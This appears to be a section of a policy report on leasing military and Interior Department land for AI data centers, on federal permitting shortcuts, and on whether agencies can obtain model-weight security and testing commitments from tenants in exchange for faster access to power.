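A company that wants federal land can also seek it from the armed forces or the Interior Department. The Army has conditionally chosen developers for two bases. Interior has approved a data center in Nevada, but its own appeals judges put the project on hold. Each landlord works under a different law and wants different things from a tenant, so a drafter can't simply reuse a clause from an Energy Department lease.

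### The military's leasing power

In section 9(b) of the July 2025 order, President Trump told the Secretary of Defense to find suitable sites on bases and "competitively lease available lands for Qualifying Projects". The leases should support the department's energy, workforce and mission needs, "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection is the military's term for protecting its people and facilities from attack, so the phrase mainly concerns protecting the base from the data center. "Security" is broad enough to cover protecting model weights, but the Secretary doesn't have to read it that way.

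The defense secretary also needs to act only when he "deems it necessary or desirable". Unlike the Energy and Interior secretaries, he doesn't have to consult the Commerce Department about which companies get land, so CAISI has no built-in opportunity to ask for a testing agreement with a company on a base.

The leases rest on 10 U.S.C. 2667. As OpenJurist reproduces it, the head of a military department may lease land on terms he believes "will promote the national defense" or be "in the public interest". The land must be under his control, not needed for public use at the time, and not "excess", meaning property the government has decided to give up. Section 2667 can be used on a busy, permanent base, while the Energy Department's best leasing statute has similar wording but covers only facilities that are closing or being reconfigured.

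A lease can't exceed five years unless the Secretary finds that a longer one would promote the national defense or be in the public interest. The Army and Air Force have offered leases of 25 to 50 years, each of which requires that finding. The lease must also let the Secretary revoke it at any time, unless he makes a similar finding to omit that power. Lenders will want that power omitted, and a department could ask for strong security terms in return.

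Tenants can pay rent in cash or in kind, but it must at least equal fair market value. The military therefore can't reward a tenant for good security with below-market rent, as the Energy Department sometimes can. But an appraiser would normally take a lease's restrictions into account, so an expensive security requirement might lower the market rent.

Congress also gets a report on some military leases. Under the U.S. Code, the report must include a finding that the deal is "directly compatible with the mission" of the base. A department could use the report to explain how it will keep foreign spies away from the base and the tenant's models.

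### The Air Force's five bases

The Air Force asked for proposals in October 2025 to lease just over 3,100 acres. Bidders had to offer market rent and a $250,000 payment, and show that they had built three AI data centers in the past three years, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025).

In its notice *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), the Department of the Air Force mostly sought money and electricity. It asked for the right of first refusal on power from any plant a developer built on the base. It might also buy computing from the data center but had no obligation to. The notice doesn't mention foreign ownership, model weights or testing, though the full solicitation may.

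The U.S. Air Force said in *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* that it would try to move the base perimeter so that builders and operators could reach the site without passing through base security. Where that wasn't feasible, those workers would have to meet the base's security requirements.

Moving the fence protects the base from the data center's staff, but it removes the gate checks that would have helped protect the data center. The same page advertises "military-patrolled federal property" as a benefit, so a bidder should ask whether the patrols would continue outside the new fence. If not, the lease needs its own rules on guards and staff vetting.

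Keeping the data center on the base has its own risks. Stacie Pettyjohn, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Defense One that letting many people onto a base creates opportunities for espionage and sabotage. She was worried about military tests and exercises. A tenant's security plan might not protect these if it covered only the servers.

The Air Force planned to choose developers by January 2026 but appears not to have announced any. At Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, the potential bidders decided not to submit proposals, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*.

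The Air Force has also explored leases for data centers at three bases in Alaska. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska* describes a February 2026 request for information, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* describes a later invitation for the same bases.

| Solicitation | Bases and acreage | Longest initial term | Status in early December 2026 |
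|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Edwards, California (2,115); Davis-Monthan, Arizona (300); Arnold, Tennessee (274); Robins, Georgia (219); McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, New Jersey (193) | 50 years | No developer announced; no proposals for Arnold |
| Army, January 2026 | Fort Bliss, Texas (1,384); Dugway, Utah (about 1,201); Fort Hood, Texas; Fort Bragg, North Carolina | 50 years | Developers conditionally chosen for Fort Bliss and Dugway; leases apparently unsigned |
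| Army, November 2026 | Nine bases, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg | 25 years | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

### The Army's first data center leases

The Army's January 2026 solicitation shows how little a security requirement may specify. Bidders had to submit a security plan for "potential cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks", in the words of DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. The Energy Department used almost the same list at Oak Ridge, and neither list makes clear whether model weights are covered.

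The U.S. Army's public notice, *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), also requires that the project "not conflict with adjacent Installation ongoing mission-related activities", which protects the base. The notice contains no rule on foreign ownership and doesn't mention AI models. The Army's stated objective was to "maximize the financial return" from spare land.

The Army attached a sample lease to its solicitation and warned bidders that "substantive lease terms and clauses are not subject to further negotiation". The Energy Department, by contrast, planned to negotiate many terms with the winner at Oak Ridge. Anyone who wants a model security clause in an Army lease should therefore get it into the sample before the Army issues the solicitation.

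A late addition is harder but may still be possible. The Army reserved the right to amend the solicitation, and it later described its talks with the winners as a chance to finalize "lease and other terms". It could also choose a bidder that offered better security but lower rent, as long as the rent was at least market value.

On March 26, 2026, the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss and the data center company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Funds managed by KKR and BlackRock own CyrusOne. The announcement names no company that will train or run models at either site. Investment funds pool money from many sources, so a foreign ownership clause should specify whether it applies to a fund's manager, its investors or both.

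The Army expected the data center at Fort Bliss to begin operating in fiscal year 2027, which ends that September, and the one at Dugway in fiscal 2029. But the Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a month after the selection, the Army had no definitive agreement with Carlyle and officials were still reviewing where the power would come from. Officials projected a demand of 3 gigawatts, which would make the Fort Bliss project larger than the Energy Department's campus at Paducah. Neither lease appears to have been signed by late November.

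The Army may get computing power as well as rent. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Fort Bliss and Dugway would support the Army's growing need for AI on the battlefield, and the Army promised more "computational capability for the warfighter" in its announcement. As at Oak Ridge, this computing power would not give the government access to a tenant's models.

If the Army buys computing under a procurement contract, the purchase can bring in stricter rules. Doran and colleagues list the usual ones, including security certification, incident reporting and audit rights. But the lease would still have to extend these rules to the commercial models.

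### A new Army competition, with a named standard

In June 2026 the Army asked for proposals to build power plants on its land, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*. In November it invited proposals for power plants at nine bases, with or without a data center, but not for data centers alone, according to Cook (2026), *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. Each project must be able to restore power to the base within an hour of a grid failure and sustain it for at least 14 days.

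This demand is costly, and it is easy to check because it sets two numbers. The Army could make model security a condition of bidding in the same way, for example by setting a deadline for reporting suspected theft.

The November solicitation also appears to include the most specific security standard of any of these land offers. The Army's first preference is for isolated data centers built to "ICD 705 standards for Top Secret workloads", according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). J News Network is a small Ohio outlet, so a bidder should confirm this in the solicitation.

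ICD 705 is the US intelligence agencies' directive on buildings and rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets, including their walls, doors, alarms and who may enter. If a company kept its servers in a facility that met this standard, physical theft of model weights would be much harder. But the standard does little to stop a hacker who breaks in over a network or an employee who is allowed in the room.

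The standard is also only a preference. The second preference is for very large data centers for AI and scientific computing, and the only published target for those is for energy efficiency. A company that trains frontier models is more likely to choose that option, since it needs a huge amount of computing and may employ people who can't get a Top Secret clearance. The Army could set a security minimum for the second option too.

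The Army can still change the document before proposals arrive. It is accepting questions until January 6, 2027, so a bidder or an outside expert could ask whether the security plan must protect customers' model weights.

### Interior's public land

The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management (BLM) manages large areas of public land, mostly in the West. Its main land law is the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976, which begins at 43 U.S.C. 1701. The act requires the department to manage land for many uses, including grazing, recreation, mining and energy.

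The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) usually authorizes infrastructure through a right-of-way, which its *BLM-authorized rights of way on public lands connect Arizona’s economy, communities* (2026) describes as permission to use a specific piece of public land for something like a power line, road or pipeline. The act also allows rights-of-way for power plants, so a developer could put its power plant on public land and its computers on private land next door. The security of the computers would then depend on whether Interior could attach conditions to a building outside its land.

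The act's list of uses doesn't mention data centers. It has a general category for other facilities that are in the public interest and need a right-of-way, but an opponent could argue that a data center, as an office-like building full of computers, doesn't fit that category.

BLM has tested this approach near Boulder City, Nevada. In 2023 it gave Townsite Solar 2, LLC a right-of-way for solar power and batteries, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (2026). After the July 2025 order, the company asked BLM to amend the grant so it could build a data center, and BLM agreed on June 26, 2026. The site covers 88.5 acres, according to BLM's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*.

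Heatmap's *How the Trump Administration Turned a Solar Farm Into a Data Center* calls this the first data center the government approved on federal land. The Energy Department's tenant at Portsmouth already had a lease by then but was still studying its site.

Titus (2026), a member of Congress from Nevada, criticized the approval, complaining that BLM had worked "quietly" while Boulder City was consulting residents about a data center on neighboring city land. The city and a coalition of environmental groups appealed the approval. On September 1 the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of judges inside the department, stayed the project, according to Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026). The stay pauses the project while the judges consider the appeal and doesn't settle whether the approval was lawful.

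Townsite began with a developer's application, so there was no solicitation in which to announce security terms and no rival bidder to offer better ones. The amendment was the natural place for security terms because BLM had written the original grant for a solar farm. An official who handles a similar request should treat it as a new project and ask who will use the computers before approving the change.

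Interior can charge companies for oversight. The Bureau of Land Management's *Right-of-Way Fees* describes a monitoring fee based on the hours officials expect to spend overseeing a grant. The holder must pay it, in addition to rent, before BLM issues the grant. BLM's inspectors are not experts in computer security, so the department would need outside help to check how a company guards its models.

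### Which landlord should ask for more

The military has the clearest power to require protection of model weights. Its leasing statute covers any base land that meets the basic conditions, and the statute expressly connects lease terms to the national defense. The military also has a strong reason to require protection, since a foreign military could use a stolen model against American forces.

| Landlord | Purpose that lease or grant terms can serve | Strongest reason to protect weights | Strongest reason to ask for access |
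|---|---|---|---|
| Military departments | National defense or the public interest | Foreign forces could use a stolen model | To use the model in military work |
| Energy Department | National security or the public interest, on some land | A stolen model could help a weapons program | To test for nuclear weapons knowledge |
| Interior Department | Mainly protecting the land, people and property nearby | To keep a crime off public land | None specific to its work |

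It is less clear which department has the better claim to access, because the military would want to use the models and the Energy Department would want to test them. Military users need a reliable service at a fair price. Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon may require a version without its usual safeguards, before the company releases the model. The Energy Department has the better claim to access for testing because it runs the weapons laboratories, but a military lease could still require that access by naming CAISI or the Energy Department as the tester.

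Interior has the weakest case on both counts. Its land law lets it set conditions to protect lives, property and the public interest in the land and its surroundings. That easily covers a fire safety rule, but a rule on securing model weights would be harder to justify. A court would also have less reason to defer to Interior on espionage than to the Defense Department. Interior's best option is probably to rely on its required consultation with Commerce, which could decline to support a company that has no testing agreement with CAISI.

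So far the military has made little visible use of its stronger position. The Energy Department published detailed rules on foreign ownership at Oak Ridge, but the public notices for the Air Force's 2025 competition and the Army's January 2026 competition contain none. The military has been most specific about rent and backup power, which it needs whether or not a base hosts AI training.

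## What faster permitting changes and what a permit can require

A lease lets a developer occupy federal land but doesn't give it permission to build. NEPA requires the agency that grants the lease to consider the environmental effects. The developer also needs an air permit for its gas turbines, a water permit if it fills protected streams or wetlands, and sometimes a review of possible harm to endangered species. Old nuclear sites also have cleanup rules.

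In sections 5 to 8 of his July 2025 order, President Trump told agencies to speed up all of these steps. He couldn't waive the laws that require them, so he mostly asked agencies to use existing shortcuts or write new ones. No agency appears to have published a measured time saving for a data center from any of these shortcuts.

| Review or permit | What the July 2025 order asked for | Results by early December 2026 |
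|---|---|---|
| NEPA | More categorical exclusions; an exemption for some federal financing | New procedures at Energy (June 2025, before the order) and Interior (February 2026) |
| FAST-41 | Public schedules, then full coverage | Coverage for a Virginia data center in April 2026 and for Portsmouth in June |
| Air | Changes to Clean Air Act rules | Guidance that exempts some off-grid power plants from acid rain rules |
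| Streams and wetlands | A decision on whether data centers need their own nationwide permit | Nationwide permits that explicitly cover data centers (January 2026) |
| Contaminated land | A search for sites, and guidance on reuse | Unclear |
| Endangered species | One consultation for ten years of common construction work | Unclear |

### Environmental review

NEPA has three levels of review. An agency writes a full environmental impact statement if an action is likely to have significant effects, and a shorter environmental assessment if it isn't sure. It can skip both if a categorical exclusion applies. Since 2023 the law has generally given agencies two years for a statement and one year for an assessment.

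Trump gave agencies 10 days to list existing exclusions that could help Qualifying Projects, and told the White House Council on Environmental Quality to work with the agencies on new ones. Exclusions help most with early steps, such as soil surveys. They cover only actions that normally have no significant effect, so they are unlikely to cover the 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants that SB Energy plans at Portsmouth.

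The Energy Department rewrote its NEPA procedures on June 30, 2025, three weeks before the order. Under its Oak Ridge solicitation, a bidder could prepare the assessment or impact statement itself, or the department could choose and direct a contractor at the bidder's expense. Both options save officials' time, but the first lets a company write the study of its own project. The department remains responsible for the decision.

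The Supreme Court made environmental reviews easier to defend in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025). Opponents of an 88-mile railway in Utah argued that the federal regulator should have studied the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Court held that the regulator didn't have to study the effects of separate projects, and told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of a review. The Energy Department would still have to study a data center and probably any power plant built to serve it, but it would face less legal risk if it left out the wells that supply the plant's gas.

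The decision also makes it harder to use NEPA for AI safety. NEPA covers effects on the physical environment that are closely connected to the agency's decision. Misuse of a model trained at the site, such as an attacker using it to help make a pathogen, is more remote than the oil drilling in Utah. Even if the department studied the danger, NEPA wouldn't require it to act on what it found.

Deference did not prevent Interior's appeals judges from halting BLM's approval of the Townsite data center in Nevada. BLM had relied on its 2023 review of an unbuilt 19-megawatt solar project, arguing that the two projects had the same location and acreage and similar construction footprints, according to *First of its kind public Nevada data center halted over review concerns*. The judges thought the opponents were likely to win because a data center differs from a solar plant in design, function, energy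 use and impact.

The judges also criticized BLM's description of the work. BLM had said the solar plant and the data center would each take "12 to 18 months" to build, but the solar plant would have taken 12 and the data center 18. Beatty Wozniak, a law firm that advises energy companies, noted that this hid a 50% increase in construction impacts. The firm tells lenders to allow 12 to 24 months for an appeal. The project was still in dispute on December 2, according to KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026), so BLM may lose more time than a new one-year assessment would have taken.

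### Signing a lease before the review is finished

At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy could either finish the environmental and historic preservation reviews before signing a lease, or sign a conditional lease first. The conditional lease would end if the department decided after the reviews not to proceed.

In the meantime, the tenant could apply for permits and do engineering and feasibility studies, but normally couldn't build or disturb the ground. The department's NEPA officer would decide which activities to allow. A conditional lease lets a developer secure the site while it raises money and designs the project.

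The department must keep a real choice, though. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court rejected a review of whale hunting because officials had signed an agreement supporting the hunt before studying its effects. A conditional lease that made withdrawal very expensive for the department could have the same problem.

As with the phased lease at Portsmouth, a drafter can use the period before construction for a security check, such as an independent test of the Security Plan. Failing the check should be a separate ground for ending the lease, because if the department used the environmental clause to end a lease over weak cybersecurity, the tenant could argue that the clause was never meant for that.

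In the larger area at Oak Ridge, the Energy Department hoped to rely on a 2011 assessment that covered a range of industrial uses. Relying on it looks risky after the Townsite stay. Rulings by Interior's judges don't bind the Energy Department, but a federal court could ask whether anyone in 2011 had considered the electricity, water and noise of an AI data center. If the department reopens the competition, a new assessment would be safer.

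### Coordinated schedules under FAST-41

Under FAST-41, the Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council (the Permitting Council) coordinates the agencies involved in a project and publishes their timetable, but FAST-41 doesn't relax the standards for any permit. The council's director reports to Congress every quarter on whether agencies keep to their timetables, according to its *FY25 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

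Under section 6 of the order, once an agency identifies a Qualifying Project, the director may list it as a "transparency project," which puts its schedule online. The director must then speed up the move to full coverage for eligible projects, which includes a comprehensive timetable and the council's help in resolving problems.

The first data center to gain coverage was an expansion near Richmond, Virginia, which the Permitting Council (2026) announced on April 2. Its developer, QTS, expects to start construction by January 2028. Portsmouth followed on June 16.

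Compute Law Blog says FAST-41 saves roughly 18 months, citing the council's accomplishments. That figure probably comes from other kinds of projects, because no data center had been in the program for more than eight months by December 2026.

The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) calls the Portsmouth project a "frontier training AI data center." Neither it nor the other announcements about the site mention any commitment to guard or test models.

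The council covers both the Energy Department's land and the private land nearby, a useful precedent for a lease whose security duties apply to the whole campus. The lead permitting agency, the Army Corps of Engineers, has no special expertise in AI, so the Energy Department would have to raise model security itself.

### Air, water, contaminated land and species

In section 7, Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change air, water, waste and chemical rules that affect Qualifying Projects. In the summer of 2026, EPA exempted "islanded" power plants, which serve a data center without connecting to the grid, from some acid rain rules, according to *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026). The exemption may not help at Portsmouth or Paducah, where utilities are part of the power plans. Large gas plants still need ordinary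 air permits, usually from state agencies.

Trump asked the Army whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit, a standing permission for work that has only minimal effects on streams and wetlands. Using one saves a developer from applying for an individual permit. In January 2026, the Army Corps of Engineers made data centers explicitly eligible for nationwide permits. The only new permit it created was for fish passage projects, according to Troutman's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026), so it evidently decided that data centers could use the existing ones.

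An earlier Supreme Court decision, *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), has probably made more difference. It sharply reduced the number of streams and wetlands that federal law protects. *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) describes an analysis of 95 Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026, which found at least 26 data centers with streamlined permits and dozens more with no wetlands permit. In Milam County, Texas, the developers of a site linked to OpenAI withdrew their application after EPA told its staff to read the ruling even more narrowly.

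The order doesn't help a developer find water. DWT's *Watt's Next?*, a law firm's guide, points out that the order covers water quality but not the supply that data centers need. A bidder in Idaho would still have to find water rights to buy.

Trump also told EPA to identify contaminated sites that data centers could use, and to write guidance on reusing them by January 19, 2026. Existing cleanup restrictions still apply when reuse is faster. At Oak Ridge, tenants can't use the groundwater. In the larger area, they also need the Energy Department's approval to dig and must keep underground vapors out of their buildings.

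For endangered species, the order calls for one broad consultation on common construction work over the next ten years. Agencies could then avoid studying the same kind of trench or access road for every project. A project with unusual effects on a local species would probably still need its own review. The nationwide water permits may also face legal problems over endangered species, according to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Army Corps reissues and modifies nationwide permits adding one new permit*.

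### The permitting law of December 2026

Trump's order had to work within existing statutes, which Congress has now changed. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which sets tighter deadlines for reviews and permits and gives developers more protection from lawsuits. Opponents of energy projects now have 150 days to sue, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

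The law should help developers get power lines built sooner but does little about local opposition. That opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers in the first half of 2026, according to a count cited by Liu and colleagues. Three days before the signing, Allsup (2026) described the rules facing developers as "more fractured than ever" in *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*.

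The law could matter more on federal land. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in September, counts leases, rights-of-way and easements as "authorizations". If the final law keeps that definition and applies its deadlines to all three, departments would have less time to negotiate security terms and should settle their standard terms before developers apply.

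Lavelle (2026) reports in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* that opponents also feared the law would lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land. If they are right, a later administration would find it harder to add security terms that the Trump administration left out.

### The environmental objections

Environmental groups argue that agencies are approving projects without finding out how much harm they will do. NRDC objects in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* that the Corps opened its nationwide permits to data centers "without assessing the distinct environmental impacts of such facilities". Agencies that permit projects one at a time can also miss their combined effect. A BloombergNEF estimate cited by Liu and colleagues suggests that the gas plants now planned for data center sites would raise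 emissions from American power generation by about 10%.

Residents object to how little warning they get. Krista Meredith, who lives near a planned Amazon-backed data center outside Canton, Ohio, told Willson that she learned of the project after construction equipment had arrived. The Corps had issued the only required federal permit without asking for public comment.

The government replies that much of this review is waste. Adam Telle, the Army official in charge of the Corps' civil works, said the new nationwide permits would spare businesses "needless delays" (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, *US Army Corps of Engineers announces finalization of nationwide permits*, 2026). The White House says the December law will lower costs and create jobs. Lobbyists for AI data centers have asked for wider use of streamlined water permits, Willson reported in May (*Energy, AI groups call for expanding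 streamlined water permits*, 2026).

The government's case is strong where agencies would otherwise repeatedly study the same minor effects, but weak at Townsite, where BLM approved a data center without studying the data center itself. The new law is harder to judge. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warned that it would fast-track "dirty" data centers, while some supporters claimed it wouldn't help data centers at all. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) argues that the law offers data centers some help but isn't an unqualified gift to the industry.

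Public notice also matters for AI security, because a comment period lets outside experts ask who will train models at a site and how the tenant will protect those models. A project approved under a categorical exclusion may not have a comment period. Titus has demanded public consultation on data centers on public land, and an agency that agreed would probably hear these questions before signing anything.

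### What a permit condition can require

A permit condition has to serve the purpose of the law behind the permit. The Clean Air Act lets officials limit a turbine's emissions and require pollution controls and operating records. Testing an AI model would not reduce air pollution, so an air permit can't require it. A developer that challenged such a condition would almost certainly win.

The Corps has somewhat more freedom, because its regulations require it to weigh the public interest, including safety and "the needs and welfare of the people". An official might argue that this covers protecting a dangerous AI model. But under the same regulations, any special condition must relate directly to the project's impacts. A condition could require a company to restore a wetland it damages, but guarding model weights has no connection to the wetland.

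| Permit or review | A condition it can support | Could it require model security or testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Limits on turbine emissions | No |
| Wetlands permit | Restoration of damaged wetlands | No |
| Endangered species review | Construction outside the breeding season | No |
| Cleanup restrictions | A ban on using groundwater | No |
| Nuclear reactor license | Guards and cybersecurity for the reactor | Only incidentally, if the same measures also protect the data center |
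| Federal lease | Duties that serve the department's mission or national security | Yes, within the limits of the leasing law |

Nuclear licenses come closest to imposing a duty to protect model weights. A company that builds a reactor on Energy Department land needs either a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the department's own authorization. Nuclear regulators can require strong defenses against sabotage, including cyberattacks. At Savannah River, where Amentum plans to add reactors later, those defenses might also make it harder to enter the data center. But they would be designed to protect the reactor, and a thief could still reach the model weights through the data center's network.

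An air permit application normally lists a site's turbines and generators, so officials can roughly estimate how much computing the site could support. The Energy Department could use that estimate to decide when to ask a tenant about frontier training.

### Offering speed in exchange for commitments

An agency can't refuse a permit because the applicant won't let CAISI test its models, but it may be able to offer extra help to an applicant that agrees to testing. For example, the Energy Department could nominate a project for FAST-41 and assign it a dedicated environmental reviewer if the tenant has adopted a named security standard and any frontier developer at the site has signed a testing agreement with CAISI.

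The order leaves agencies room to nominate well-protected projects first. Its Federal Register text says the director "may" list a Qualifying Project once an agency identifies it, and sets no standard for which projects an agency must identify. The Energy Department could reasonably favor well-protected projects because it has a national security mission. The Corps would have a harder time moving a wetlands application up the queue on security grounds, because courts can reject a decision based on factors that Congress didn't intend the agency to consider.

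The department's offer also has to give developers more than they're already entitled to. If the department slowed other reviews to make its faster one more attractive, it could miss its legal deadlines, and applicants could sue over unreasonable delay. A developer can apply for full FAST-41 coverage itself, and a project that meets the law's criteria doesn't need the department's nomination. The Portsmouth campus already has coverage, so the department would need to offer something else there.

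No agency appears to have offered faster permits in exchange for commitments on model security or testing. A developer that applies for FAST-41 coverage has to describe its project's purpose, feasibility, federal financing and required permits, according to PolicyRisk. That list doesn't include model security or testing.

Congress has linked faster permitting to one duty on data centers. Liu and colleagues report that the December law requires large data centers to pay for infrastructure instead of passing the cost on to other electricity customers, although the details remain unclear. Lawmakers could have added a duty to protect model weights in the same way, but none of the section headings in the Senate's September version mentions one.

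Financial help gives an agency more room to bargain than a permit does. The support that Commerce must set up under section 3 of the order could also include loan guarantees and "offtake agreements", which are promises to buy what a project produces. Agencies had to identify existing aid they could offer, "consistent with the protection of national security". Lenders normally set conditions, so an agency could ask for a security plan before it pays, provided the loan program's statute allows that condition.

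### Federal loans and the 50 percent rule

Section 5(c) of the order is meant to keep many federal loans and grants outside NEPA. The order presumes that an agency lacks substantial control over a project if federal aid makes up less than half of the total cost. This could reassure a developer who fears that accepting strict safety terms with a federal loan would trigger a NEPA review.

Suppose the government lends $4.5 billion to a $10 billion project. The loan is 45% of the cost, so the presumption applies and the loan by itself wouldn't require a NEPA review. A $5 billion loan would be exactly 50%, and the presumption wouldn't apply. For a $100 billion campus like the one at Paducah, the government could lend just under $50 billion and the presumption would still apply.

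The percentage depends on how officials define the project. If the $4.5 billion pays for a $6 billion power plant and they count the plant as a separate project, the share rises to 75%. An agency should therefore state what it counts as the project before it relies on the presumption.

Strict safety terms wouldn't necessarily defeat the presumption. NEPA's test is whether the agency has "sufficient control and responsibility" over how the recipient uses the money or over the effect of the action. Requiring a developer to let CAISI test finished models or to keep model weights encrypted gives the government no say over where the developer builds or which turbines it buys.

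If security terms required the agency to approve the building's design, select its equipment and release the money in stages after inspections, opponents could argue that the agency controlled the project even with a 45% share. A court would apply the statute, which the president's presumption can't override. A drafter could reduce this risk by setting security goals, letting the developer choose how to build, and having an independent auditor check the results.

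The rule covers financial aid and doesn't exempt leases, so a tenant would not lose an exemption if model security or testing duties were added to its lease. Losing the exemption is a more serious concern for a project on private land, where a federal loan might be the only federal action involved. Without the exemption, the developer could face a review it would otherwise avoid.

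## Whether the offer is valuable enough to buy commitments

An agency gets nothing from a strong security term if the developer reads it and builds somewhere else. Before signing, a developer will compare the federal site, conditions included, with the best private site it could get. It should accept the conditions only if

C < L + T − F

All four amounts are in dollars per year:

- C is what the conditions add to the developer's costs.
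- L is what the developer saves on land.
- T is what it gains by getting power sooner than at the private site. If the federal site is slower, T is negative.
- F is the extra cost of having the government as a landlord, including environmental studies, inspections, restoring the land and the risk of new demands later.

C covers only extra spending, so a testing clause adds little to it for a bidder that already has an agreement with CAISI.

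### The sums for a 1-gigawatt campus

Estimates of the capital cost per gigawatt vary widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects up to $47 billion with Nvidia's newer chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The exact figure matters little in comparing the two sites, because most of the money would go to much the same chips and buildings on either one.

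Land also adds little to the offer's value. At Savannah River, where Amentum plans a 1-gigawatt data center, the NNSA expected to lease 250 to 450 acres. Even at $1 million an acre, a deliberately high assumption for a rural site, 450 acres of similar private land would cost $450 million, about 1% of Foxconn's figure. If the developer's cost of capital is 10% a year, free land would save it $45 million a year. The actual saving is usually near zero, because the armed forces must charge market rent and the Energy Department normally does.

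Developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price or about access to land, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

Let P be the campus's yearly profit after all costs, including the cost of capital, and let C be the yearly cost of the federal conditions. On the federal site, the developer earns P − C a year from the start. On the private site, it earns P a year but starts a year later, which at a 10% discount rate is equivalent to earning P ÷ 1.1 a year from the start. Leaving out land and the costs of having a federal landlord, the developer should accept the conditions if P − C is more than P ÷ 1.1, which means C is less than about 9% of P. A six-month head start would justify conditions costing a little under 5% of P.

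P depends on who holds the lease. A landlord that rents out buildings with power might charge $150,000 to $250,000 per megawatt per month, according to the trade site Data Center Post, which comes to $1.8 billion to $3 billion a year for a gigawatt. Physical infrastructure makes up about $15 billion of Bernstein's estimate. The research group Epoch AI converts building costs into yearly costs at a rate of about 13%, which would make that $15 billion about $1.9 billion a year. The landlord would therefore make between nothing and $1.1 billion a year.

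A cloud company that also owns the chips has more revenue and more costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated revenue of $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, and Epoch AI puts the total annual cost at about $8.5 billion. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that a company selling access to its own models can take in $100 billion per gigawatt a year, with gross margins above 90%.

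| Who holds the lease | Yearly profit per gigawatt | Conditions a year's head start could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord renting out buildings with power | $0 to $1.1 billion | Up to $100 million a year |
| Cloud company that owns the chips | $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion | $140 million to $320 million a year |
| Developer selling access to its own models | Up to $90 billion, before training and research costs | Up to $8.2 billion a year |

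These numbers are rough. If chips last only three years, Epoch AI's estimate of the annual cost rises to about $13 billion and the cloud company's profit disappears. The last row is a best case, since computers training a model bring in no revenue until the company sells the result. But the gap between the rows is too large to be explained by errors in the estimates. The company that trains the models gains most from early power, while the government usually negotiates with a landlord, which gains least. If a department asks a landlord for expensive security, the landlord will probably refuse unless it can pass the cost on to its customer.

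There appears to be no public estimate of the cost of protecting a whole campus against a foreign intelligence service, but the value of the head start can be compared with the cost of individual measures. In the middle of its range, the head start would let the cloud company afford about $230 million a year. Stronger walls, doors and guard posts that made the buildings 10% more expensive would use up just under $200 million. A rule that slowed the computers by 2% would cost about $220 million in lost revenue. A drafter could therefore require a fair amount of physical security, but very little that makes the chips less productive.

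The main cost of testing is the wait. In the best case for the model developer, a week with the whole campus idle would cost about $1.7 billion. In practice, the campus could keep serving older models during testing, but a developer will still ask how long the testers may take. A fixed time limit makes the clause much cheaper to accept.

Whether the offer is valuable enough to buy commitments depends on how much of a head start it gives. With no head start, the cloud company could afford conditions costing at most $45 million a year, and only if the land were free. A second year's head start would add roughly $200 million.

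### Whether federal sites are faster

The value of a federal site depends on the developer's best alternative, which for many companies is now a gas plant on private land. Such a plant avoids the wait for grid power, which is up to seven years for data centers in Northern Virginia, according to CSIS. Almost any federal site would look quick compared with that wait, but not necessarily compared with a private gas plant.

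Such a plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. They expected about 3 gigawatts of American computing capacity to run on on-site power by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI was about to open a 1.4-gigawatt off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas. The Energy Department's campus at Paducah, which is not much larger, won't be finished until 2031 or 2032.

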